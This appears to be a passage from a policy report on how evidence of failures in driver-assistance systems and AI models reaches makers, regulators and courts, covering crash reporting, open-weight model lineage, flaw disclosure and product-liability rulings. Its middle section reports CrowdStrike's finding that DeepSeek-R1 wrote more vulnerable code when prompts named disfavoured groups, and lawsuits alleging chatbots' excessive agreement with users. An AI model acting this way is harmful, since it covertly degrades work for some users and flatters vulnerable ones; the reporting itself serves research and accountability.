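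In its letters, NHTSA asked Tesla for explanations and documents by 21 November 2025, but did not find that Tesla had broken the order. The audit has therefore established that many reports came long after the crashes, but not that Tesla concealed them.

### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over an earlier crash shows what can happen when the car maker holds the best copy of the evidence. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle while the driver was reaching for his dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside that vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

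The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent crash data, including video, to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. During the lawsuit, Tesla said it could not find the data. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla then located the file. Tesla's lawyer denied that the company had hidden anything and said it had believed it did not have the data.

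The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the system had detected the hazard and failed to warn the driver. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. We cannot tell how much the dispute over the file affected the jurors, who also heard evidence about Autopilot's design and how Tesla had promoted it.

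The crash happened two years before the Standing General Order, but the order would not have given the plaintiffs the file anyway, because it requires only a short report to the regulator. Without an expert able to recover deleted records, the plaintiffs might have had to accept Tesla's statement that there was nothing to hand over. Telemetry can therefore help a maker learn from a crash while leaving everyone else more dependent on the maker if the car does not keep its own copy.

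### Why the counts cannot rank safety

The number of crashes a company reports depends on how many its cars have and what share of them it learns about. Suppose one maker's cars have 100 reportable crashes in 100 million miles, and it learns of 90 through telemetry. Another maker's cars have 100 reportable crashes in 20 million miles, but it relies on complaints and learns of 10. The first maker reports nine times as many crashes as the second, although its cars crash at one-fifth the rate.

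Mileage data would solve only part of this problem, because the second maker would still appear to have the lower rate, with 0.5 reported crashes per million miles against 0.9 for the first. An outsider would also need to estimate the missing crashes, perhaps by matching police or insurance records to cars with the system on. Road type matters too, because a system used mainly on motorways faces different hazards from one used in cities.

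NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA describes the reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. That is reasonable for an agency deciding what to investigate, because ten detailed reports of cars hitting stationary vehicles at night may be enough to open an investigation, even if nobody knows how many similar crashes went unreported. But a buyer cannot use the database to choose the safer car, and a maker that improves its telemetry may look worse as a result.

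### Private cars and robotaxi fleets

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, develops its driving system and also operates the cars. Its staff can see that a car has stopped unexpectedly, speak to the passengers and inspect the damage when the car returns to the depot, so the company does not need an owner to complain. This makes a robotaxi much more like a hosted service than a privately owned Tesla or Ford is, even though all of them are physical products.

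In estimating the cost of training staff to report crashes, NHTSA assumes that companies with automated driving systems "normally monitor all crashes" and need no extra training. It expects about 5,425 crash reports a year from these companies and 3,704 from makers of Level 2 cars, although Level 2 systems are on millions of vehicles and automated fleets are far smaller. This is partly because companies must also report minor damage for automated cars, and probably also because the operators of these cars miss fewer crashes.

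A company that operates its own fleet will normally know when a crash has occurred, which removes the most basic problem in the Ford cases. It may still not learn about injuries, for example if a cyclist leaves the scene and goes to hospital the next morning. An operator may also withhold what it knows from regulators, as General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise did with video of a crash in 2023.

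### Should a maker have a duty to look?

Consumer Reports proposed closing the gap by requiring any maker that is technically able to receive data or monitor its cars' performance to identify crashes and report them. It pointed to Ford, which was collecting data to develop BlueCruise while relying on other people to tell it about deaths.

We can test the proposal on Ford's two crashes. In Philadelphia, the car's emergency-call system called 911, and NTSB reports that Ford also received crash data, but not BlueCruise's status. The driver-monitoring programme had separately recorded hands-free driving 23 seconds before impact, within the order's 30-second window. Ford could probably have found this crash by matching the two records. In San Antonio, the emergency-call system made no call, so Ford had only messages that stopped. A car can also stop sending messages because it has parked or lost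 its signal, so a search of the existing data might well have missed the crash.

A duty to look would therefore have helped in one case and perhaps not in the other. It could also be read broadly or narrowly, and both readings would cause problems. Almost any car with a modem can technically send crash data, so a broad reading would require makers to redesign their telemetry. A narrow reading would cover only data they already receive, so a maker could reduce its duties by collecting less, which would strengthen the general incentive not to look.

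In letters of April 2026, NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require all new Level 2 cars to have telemetry that notifies the maker of reportable crashes, and crash recorders that store whether the system was on, what alerts it gave and any faults. This would prevent makers from choosing a less informative design. But it would not apply to cars already on the road, and some crashes would still go unreported where there is no mobile signal or the impact destroys the modem.

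The time of a crash, the airbag's status and whether driver assistance was on would be enough for the maker to begin an inquiry. Owners may reasonably object to their cars sending data about them, so regulators could require only this information from every car and leave richer data, such as continuous location or video from inside the cabin, to the owner's consent.

In May 2026, NHTSA kept its definition of notice unchanged, saying that it already covers information from any source, not only telemetry. Under that definition, a maker can't ignore complaints just because its telemetry shows nothing, but the definition doesn't help when a maker receives no information at all. The best rule would probably combine the two proposals by requiring new cars to send a minimum signal and requiring makers to search the data they already hold for signs of a crash.

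### AI on phones and customers' own servers

The same problem is harder with a language model that runs on a phone or a hospital's server. The text can stay on the device, which is often why the customer chose this kind of model. The developer may receive software crash reports, usage totals and whatever feedback the user decides to send, but these don't necessarily include the answer that caused harm.

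Apple, which runs some of its AI features on the phone itself, described in April 2025 how it learns about their use without collecting individual prompts. For its custom emoji feature, it queries the phones of users who share analytics for a particular fragment of text. The phones send anonymous responses with random errors mixed in, so Apple can estimate which prompts are popular but cannot discover rare ones. This method protects privacy well and suits a company that wants to improve common requests, but it would miss a dangerous answer to an unusual question.

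When an AI system runs on a customer's server, the data its maker receives depends on the contract and the network. Connected software might send its version, workload and error codes, but these would not reveal the tenfold morphine dose. A fully disconnected installation, such as the version of Google's Gemini described earlier, sends the maker nothing.

A duty to look would be harder to apply here than to cars. Airbag deployment is a fairly reliable sign that something has gone wrong, and a car can easily detect it without identifying the cause. A language model gives no such signal when its answer is wrong. The nearest substitute may come from elsewhere in the hospital, such as a pharmacist rejecting a dose or an infusion pump's safety limit blocking it. The hospital could send its supplier a short notice of each such event, with the model version and the disputed dose but no patient's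 name. Someone would have to connect the pharmacy's system to the assistant's log before the failure happens.

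## Open weights: where evidence of failure goes when the developer runs nothing

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model, unlike one that buys AI software from a supplier, may have nobody to contact when the model gives a wrong answer. Several parties each hold part of the evidence of the failure, and many of them have little reason to pass it on.

### Who holds the evidence

Consider again the small software company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on drug references and sells it to a hospital. Suppose it also rents another company's machines to run the model. After the tenfold morphine dose, each of these parties could know something:

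| Party | What it can see | Reasons to speak or stay quiet | Whom it could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The child's chart; the prompt and output, if the product logs them | Wants the fault fixed, but may blame the nurse or fear a lawsuit | The integrator |
| Integrator (the software company) | Complaints from all its customers; their logs, if contracts allow | Wants a reliable product, but can fix it quietly | The developer or a public database |
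| Company hosting the model | Traffic from many customers, if it keeps any | Little reason to look unless its own set-up is at fault | The integrator or the developer |
| Repository, such as Hugging Face | Downloads, stated origins and public comments, but no prompts | Wants people to trust the models it distributes | The developer and visitors to the model's page |
| Researcher | The weights, and any fault that tests reproduce | Gains credit by publishing | The developer or the public |
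| The child's family | The injury | Wants an explanation or compensation | The hospital, a lawyer or a newspaper |

The integrator is the most important of these because it hears from several hospitals and knows which model it started from. But it can make its own customers safer without telling anyone, for example by adding a check that blocks abnormally large doses. Other companies that built on the same model would still have the fault.

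Some integrators do not disclose which model they use. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed it for an explanation. A customer who found a fault in Composer 2 before then would have had no reason to report it to Moonshot.

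Government use can cut the developer off from all evidence of failure. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified networks with no outside connection and no relationship with OpenAI. If an official found a fault, secrecy rules might prevent them from describing it to the company.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests tracking the effects of open models through the channels that distribute them, since developers may be poorly equipped to do it. This could show which models are popular, but a repository records only the download, not what happens afterward. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. That count doesn't measure use, because one download might serve every ward in a hospital and many others might come from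 one programmer's automated tests, which fetch the same file every night.

### Tracing a fault through modified copies

Suppose the integrator does report the wrong dose. The developer now needs to know whether the fault came from the original weights or from something that happened to them later. If everyone has kept their files, an investigator can put the nurse's question to each version in turn:

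1. The original weights.
2. The fine-tuned weights.
3. The copy that the hosting company runs, which it may have compressed to save memory.
4. The complete product, with its instructions and drug references.

If the error appears in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model, fine-tuning is the likely cause. Hacker and Holweg recommend this kind of comparison in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They argue that it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the later customisation if the base model behaves well under standard test conditions.

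That seems right as a starting point, but standard tests may not include children's doses, and a fault can have more than one cause. For example, the original model might be poor at decimals but usually catch its mistakes by rechecking the arithmetic. Fine-tuning on short drug entries could then make it stop rechecking. The developer would have released a model with a fragile safeguard, and the integrator would have broken that safeguard without noticing. Research cited in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless and widely used.

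Chance also complicates the comparison, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model drops the decimal point once in 1,000 answers, an investigator who runs the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no error. It would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

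The investigator also has to know which model the failed one was built from, and the records are poor. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), Hugging Face lets people name the base model they started from, but this is optional and unverified, and more than 60% of models there document no parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites research showing that a vast proportion of models derive from a small set of base designs, without consistent version records. A fault in one popular base model could therefore be present in many products whose makers have no easy way to find out.

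Researchers have begun to use a model's weights to infer its parents, the models it was built from. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a sample of the weights with samples from known base models, which requires downloading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes for the full model. They tested it on 15 models whose makers had documented their origins, against eight possible parents. It identified the right parent in all 13 cases where one of the eight was the parent, and reported no false matches among the other 107 pairings. The result is impressive, but the test was small, and even a low error rate would produce many mistakes across the millions of models on Hugging Face.

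The same tool can analyse merged models, whose weights are roughly a weighted average of those of two or more parent models. If someone mixed 60% of model A with 40% of model B, each sampled number should be close to 60% of A's number plus 40% of B's, so the tool can work out the proportions. But an investigator can't tell from the proportions which parent a fault came from, because model B might have caused all of the trouble with decimals while contributing only 40% of the mixture.

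Identifying a model's parent is harder for an outsider who cannot get the weights, as with a product like Composer 2. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) presents a method that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to chosen texts. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities a model assigns to its training texts, and models derived from it inherit the change. The method identified the right parent 74% of the time, but only when the researchers had the fine-tuning examples, which an outsider rarely has. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for which of two related models came first, but it requires both sets of weights.

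Even knowing the base model may not help much to explain a failure if the integrator has changed the model heavily. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2 came from the base model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the company trained Kimi, the base model, further on a large body of code and then rewarded it for completing programming tasks well. After that much training, a fault in the final model could easily come from Cursor's changes.

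Developers could make copies easier to trace by hiding an identifying mark, or watermark, in the weights before release. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. They also found no mention of any method for tracing copies in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. Some developers may use such methods without reporting it, but an investigator who does not know about a watermark cannot look for it.

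### What outsiders can find in a fixed copy

Open weights make faults easier to find. Anyone with the hardware to run the model can test it as often as they like, inspect its internal workings, and compare results with others who have identical files. A hosted model may change between tests, and its operator does not have to show outsiders its filters or hidden instructions.

In January 2025 Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, found four bugs in Phi-4, an open-weight model that Microsoft had just released. By Unsloth's account, they noticed a stray marker on the first run and an unwanted prompt for a reply on later runs. They then read the code and recognised a fine-tuning problem they had seen in other companies' models. The bugs were in the files that control how text enters and leaves the model, not in the weights. Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes*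 (2025) explains that one bug could make a fine-tuned model keep writing without stopping.

Other people had already seen the symptoms. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison recalled getting odd text at the end of Phi-4's answers a few days earlier. He learned the reason only from the Hans' work. Unsloth published corrected copies and sent the fixes to Microsoft for review. In *Request to fix bugs quicker next time*, a post on Phi-4's Hugging Face page, a user complained that Microsoft took almost a month to adopt one of the fixes. By then, the user wrote, many people had a faulty copy that they would probably never update.

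*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports a fault in the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 that an ordinary user would be unlikely to notice. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank or an organisation based in Tibet. They ran every combination five times, making 30,250 prompts. Another AI model then graded the security of the code. On a sample that a person had also graded, it judged whether code was vulnerable with 91% accuracy.

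With no such description, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%, although the location had nothing to do with the task. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of those cases, its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the work, followed by a sudden refusal.

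CrowdStrike chose to run the downloaded weights because DeepSeek's app and API might have added filters. The test had no filters, so the refusals had to come from the weights. A researcher who sent the same prompts to a hosted service would have seen the refusals but could not have ruled out a filter.

The researchers also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It showed much the same bias, often more strongly. The bias apparently came from R1, but the smaller model's weights descend from Llama, so a tool that compares weights would probably trace the bias to Meta rather than DeepSeek.

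CrowdStrike could not establish why R1 behaved this way. Its best guess was that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had side effects on unrelated work. Checking this would require details of the training, which open-weight developers usually do not publish. CrowdStrike published its results to encourage further research, and its post does not mention warning DeepSeek beforehand.

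Outsiders find the faults they think to test for. CrowdStrike chose political topics partly because bias there was easy to anticipate, and a security company is less likely to check children's morphine doses. Testing also requires suitable equipment. R1 has 671 billion weights, so a small hospital would struggle to run the full model even once, let alone 30,000 times. And a test can show that a fault exists without showing how many people it has harmed.

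### Where to send a report

Someone who finds a flaw in open weights often has to improvise a way to report it. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) surveyed research on the security of language models, most of it on open-weight models, and found no paper that reported whether its authors had tried to warn the developer before publishing. For models from smaller organisations, it suggests posting on the model's GitHub or Hugging Face page, or emailing the people who wrote the paper that introduced the model.

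Unsloth lists bug fixes for models including gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4, with links to pages on GitHub, Hugging Face, Reddit and Hacker News. Public posts like these are quick and also reach other users. They are a good way to report a bug such as a misplaced marker in Phi-4, but a poor way to report a flaw that criminals could exploit before anyone has a fix.

Ordinary software has a better-developed system for such cases. According to dri.es, someone who finds a security hole in Drupal reports it privately, and the project's security team prepares a fix before publishing a warning that tells site owners to upgrade. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a similar process for AI, covering other flaws as well as security holes.

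*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were the only developers whose forms it included. Google and OpenAI also release open-weight models, but each company's forms accept reports only about its own systems. The survey was not a complete list, so other open-weight developers may well accept reports by email or on their model pages.

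Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left further details to a free-text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version and how the person accessed the model. For open weights, the developer would also need to know exactly which file the integrator started from, what fine-tuning and compression followed, and what settings the hosting company used.

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built, continues work that Longpre and others published in 2025. A reporter fills in one form of up to 30 questions, six of them required, and can send it to many developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. If the report names a particular model, the tool adds the organisations likely to be concerned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama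 3.3".

This would save researchers a lot of repeated work, but it depends on the reporter knowing which model is involved. A nurse who knows only the name of the hospital's product cannot supply the right tag. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning, and this is probably the most important gap for open weights.

Hacker and Holweg propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which could help fill the gap. A report about the hospital's product could then go to the integrator, the developer of the base model, and other companies that built on the same weights. But integrators would have to register their models, and some would probably prefer to keep their suppliers secret.

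A developer could instead make reporting a condition of its licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines three ways a developer can influence people who use its weights: documentation, an acceptable-use policy and the licence. But it finds that the permissive licences common among open models leave little legal room for restrictions on use.

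Users often neglect even the simple conditions in these licences. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether applications kept the copyright notices of the models they used, as permissive licences require. Where a model came with proper licence documents, only 5.75% of applications kept its notice. Copying a notice takes little effort and admits no fault, so integrators would probably comply even less often with a condition that required them to report their own failures.

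Developers can also gather evidence before they release the weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the European Union's voluntary code of practice encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring afterwards is difficult. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through an API, and published the weights last.

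While the model runs only on the developer's machines, the developer can learn from failures as the operator of any hosted service can. But Z.AI introduced the stages because of concern about misuse, and partners checking whether a model helps with cyberattacks may never ask it about a drug dose.

### Counting open-weight failures in public databases

The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). There appears to be no published count of how many involved open weights. Producing one would be hard because entries name the AI system, but the name often doesn't show how it was deployed. For example, CrowdStrike notes that "DeepSeek" can mean the company, any of several models, a phone app or an API.

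In a second public collection, for example, the OECD's entry on CrowdStrike's research, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), attributes the flawed code to the "Chinese AI system DeepSeek". Someone counting open-weight incidents from that description would have to guess whether to include it.

Even if a careful count turned out low, it would not show that open-weight models rarely fail. Ezell and colleagues point out that both collections find their incidents in news articles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that so many harms go unreported that these databases are best treated as a lower bound for most kinds of harm. Failures of open-weight models are also harder to identify in news reports. A journalist writing about the morphine overdose could name the hospital and perhaps the software company, but could name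 the underlying model only if someone disclosed it. As with car crashes, calculating a failure rate also requires a measure of use, which nobody has for open-weight models.

Openness can also raise the count. CrowdStrike's findings came from a laboratory test that public weights made possible, and the company did not report that the flawed code had harmed anyone. A database could therefore record many flaws researchers found in open models but few of the injuries those models caused.

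A fairer comparison would start with the harm. If hospitals sent suppliers notices of rejected doses, they could also count how many doses each model had suggested. That would give a failure rate for each model, however it was deployed.

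## How US courts decide whether software is a product or a service

Suppose the parents of the child who received the tenfold morphine dose have obtained the hospital chart and the assistant's answer. What they must prove depends partly on whether the assistant is legally a product or a service, because strict liability is available only for products. If it is a service, they will usually have to prove negligence.

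Plaintiffs can sue for negligence whether software is a product or a service. If it is a product, they can also claim that it was defective, and they commonly bring both claims. The defect claim is not always much easier to prove. Many states let a plaintiff prove a design defect by showing that the design's risks outweighed its benefits, which takes much of the same evidence as showing that a careful company would have designed it differently. Classifying software as a product probably matters most when a developer tested its model sensibly and still released one with a dangerous fault.

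### The Restatement's test and the mushroom book

US product liability is mostly state law, but courts in many states consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published it as a statement of the general rules. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Electricity and other things that are not quite tangible can also count if people distribute and use them much like physical goods. Services do not count, even when a business sells them.

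The Restatement takes no official position on software. Its drafters seem to have favoured treating mass-produced software as a product, but not necessarily software written for one customer, according to *Pretrial Order No. 17* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in litigation against Uber.

Judges have been slower to accept that software is a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write that the prevailing theory is that it is not, although they see courts starting to move away from that view. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes it as unclear whether strict liability will apply to language models, because courts have typically viewed software as a service.

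Part of the reluctance comes from cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. It reasoned that the book's paper and binding were a product but its ideas were not, and it feared that liability without fault would discourage people from publishing. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them much as they use a compass. It also suggested in passing that software might be a defective product if it failed to produce the intended result.

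An AI assistant that suggests a morphine dose resembles both the mushroom book and the pilot's chart. Like the mushroom pickers, the nurse reads a statement, but relies on it as an instrument, the way a pilot relies on a chart.

### Judging one feature at a time

Lawsuits against social media companies made courts face this question on a large scale. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from many claims about what other people post, so plaintiffs sued over the platforms' design instead. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes hundreds of federal lawsuits in which children, parents, school districts and state attorneys general challenged specific platform features.

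National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two approaches from 2023. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, a California state judge considered Facebook as a whole, found it more like a service than a product, and dismissed a negligent design claim. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media cases, asked whether each feature the plaintiffs had challenged worked like something tangible, rather than classifying whole platforms. For example, she found that age checks and parental controls resembled child locks on medicine bottles and televisions, so claims about them could proceed under product law.

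Under this method, one app can contain both products and services. But the result can depend on which physical object the judge chooses for comparison, and lawyers can describe the same failing in ways that suggest different comparisons.

### The Uber rulings

Judge Charles Breyer applied the method to lawsuits against Uber by passengers who allege that drivers sexually assaulted or harassed them and that the company could have done more to prevent it. He first had to decide whether the app could be a product. The plaintiffs argued that it was tangible because downloading it has tiny physical effects on a phone. In *Pretrial Order No. 17*, Breyer called this "too clever by half" and relied instead on the Restatement's comparison with physical goods. Uber designs the app and distributes it through app stores, and passengers install it on their phones and use it like a household appliance.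 He reasoned that if Uber sold a small plug-in button that summoned a car, nobody would deny that the button was a product.

Uber replied that people download the app to get a ride, and that a ride is a service. Breyer thought the precedents Uber cited addressed a different question, namely which companies in a supply chain can be liable for a defective item. A rafting company that takes customers down a river is not strictly liable for a defect in the raft, but the raft's manufacturer can be. Uber both provides the ride and makes the app, so it could be liable as the app's maker.

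He then sorted the alleged failings. The last two rows of the table come from his later ruling, *Pretrial Order No. 28* (2025), on complaints from bellwether plaintiffs, whose cases serve as test trials for the rest.

| What Uber allegedly failed to do | Category | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Record video or audio during rides | Product | Concerns how the app works |
| Send an automatic alert when a car leaves its route | Product | Tracking devices on sale have similar alerts |
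| Check drivers' backgrounds properly | Service | Concerns Uber's hiring practices |
| Monitor rides for known patterns of assault, including by GPS | Service | Concerns how carefully Uber runs its rides |
| Let passengers choose a driver of the same gender | Product | A control that the passenger operates, like a parental lock |
| Stop its algorithm from making risky pairings of passenger and driver | Service | Does the work of a taxi dispatcher |

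The route alert and the GPS monitoring are nearly the same safeguard, since both would use the car's location to prevent the same assault. But the alert is a function of the app, while the monitoring is a task for the company. Breyer accepted that the distinction is sometimes a fine one, but thought it necessary because otherwise every careless act by a company with an app could become a strict liability claim. His concern is reasonable, but the distinction gives plaintiffs an obvious reason to describe whatever went wrong as a missing feature.

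The pairing algorithm is the most relevant example for AI. Breyer had already classed supervision by Uber's employees as a service, and he rejected the plaintiffs' attempt to distinguish an algorithm's work from it. He also cited earlier decisions that neither an algorithm estimating a criminal defendant's risk of absconding nor algorithms tailoring social media to each user were products. If a dispatcher's work remains a service when a program does it, a court could also treat a pharmacist's advice as a service when a program gives it.

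Although the plaintiffs had won the argument over whether the software was a product, Breyer dismissed their product claims in 2024, with permission to try again. The complaints did not explain how a missing feature had caused each assault. A route alert, for example, would not have helped a passenger whose driver never left the route. In 2025 he let claims about recording proceed, even though four drivers had allegedly ended the ride before the assault, because a driver who knew the app was recording might have behaved differently.

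These rulings do not bind other courts. Breyer was predicting how state courts would apply their own law, and several state trial judges have held that the Uber app is not a product. Others have ruled the opposite way, sometimes after little analysis. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge allowed a strict liability claim to continue simply because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product, and left the evidence for later.

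### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for Garcia's product liability claims, but only so far as those claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (order quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Parts of the complaint concerned expression, such as sexual conversations and characters' remarks about suicide. Conway let the product claims proceed because Garcia alleged that design defects in the app had made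 those conversations possible.

Law firms have described the scope of this ruling differently. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* suggests a change for software in general, while Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* limits the ruling to defects in this app's design. The narrower reading is closer to what Conway wrote. But her reasoning about causes could apply more widely than her definition, because a plaintiff can trace almost any harmful answer to a design choice, including a decision not to filter it.

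Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and she did not find that the app was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, gives an example of why this matters. Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might read too much meaning into a model's text. Conway accepted this as support for the claim that Google knew the product was defective, but she could not yet consider evidence of how Google had responded to the warning.

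Those allegations will not go to trial. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, and, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had settled. The ruling is still useful to plaintiffs in other cases, but other judges are free to disagree with it.

### Where the parts of a chatbot would fall

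Courts would probably treat a chatbot's age check as a product more readily than any other part of it, since Judge Gonzalez Rogers has already done so for age checks on social media. The plaintiff would still have to show that the lack of an age check caused the injury, which is impossible if the injured user was 40.

Memory is harder to classify. A switch for turning it off resembles Uber's missing gender option, but the process that selects old conversations and uses them to shape a new reply is more like the pairing algorithm, because it tailors the output to one person.

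Whether a filter counts as a product or a service may depend on what it does when it detects danger. The Uber plaintiffs compared safer pairing to an automatic shut-off valve. Breyer rejected the comparison because safer pairing would have changed the system's results rather than stopped it. A filter that ends a conversation about suicide methods does stop the system, so it is more like a shut-off valve. Training that makes the model answer more gently would be closer to the pairing algorithm. If employees read flagged conversations and decide whether to call the police, they are almost certainly performing a service.

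An assistant's answers are the part of it least likely to count as a product. An answer that gives the wrong morphine dose is expression within the app, in Conway's terms, and it is also advice to one person about one patient. The parents would have a stronger case if they alleged that the assistant had no check to block abnormal doses, because that claim would concern a feature. Their injury and most of their evidence would be the same.

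National Law Review points out that developers may also argue that nobody programmed a particular output, so the usual search for a safer design does not suit generative AI. A claim about a missing check would help the parents meet this argument. They would only need to show that a simple check on the model's answer was feasible and would have caught the mistake, without explaining why the model dropped the decimal point.

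### The companies' objections and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

In May 2026 Google asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the suicide of a Florida man who had used its Gemini chatbot. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argued that the complaint used the language of design but was really about Gemini's output, and that such claims usually fail because of the free-speech questions they raise. Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) also reports Google's argument that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability.

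Google's objection is strong when the proposed redesign would effectively require the model to express different views, but weaker when the redesign is an age check or a limit on doses. A court can assess those without deciding which opinions a chatbot should express. Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech is also an open question. In *Garcia*, Conway said she was not prepared to hold that it was at that stage.

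California has the largest coordinated group of these cases. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a request to bring 12 lawsuits against OpenAI before one judge, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. OpenAI supported the request, but the parents of Adam Raine, whose case is among the 12, opposed it. The order paused further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over, so that one judge could decide the questions common to all the cases, including whether ChatGPT is a product.

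The plaintiffs who asked for coordination allege several design defects: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user, pressure to keep talking, and availability at all hours. A judge who considered these separately might well treat the memory as a product feature but the constant availability as part of a service. The proceeding is officially titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings.

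If the product claims survive, the plaintiffs may not have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of every feature. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that the Raines also rely on what ordinary customers expect. Under that test, jurors would ask whether ChatGPT was as safe as its users would reasonably expect.

The group of cases in JCCP 5431 is likely to grow. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more cases in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and that the organisation expects them to join the group.

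### Winning without the product label

A plaintiff can win without showing that software is a product. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The judge overseeing California's state social media cases had rejected the product claims in 2023 but allowed negligence claims to continue, so the jurors did not have to decide whether Instagram and YouTube were products. The SCOCAblog article argues that California should still extend product law to platform features.

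Negligence claims can also be hard to win, especially when a third person does the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Treating ChatGPT as a product would not entirely remove this problem, because the plaintiff would still have to link a defect to the shooting.

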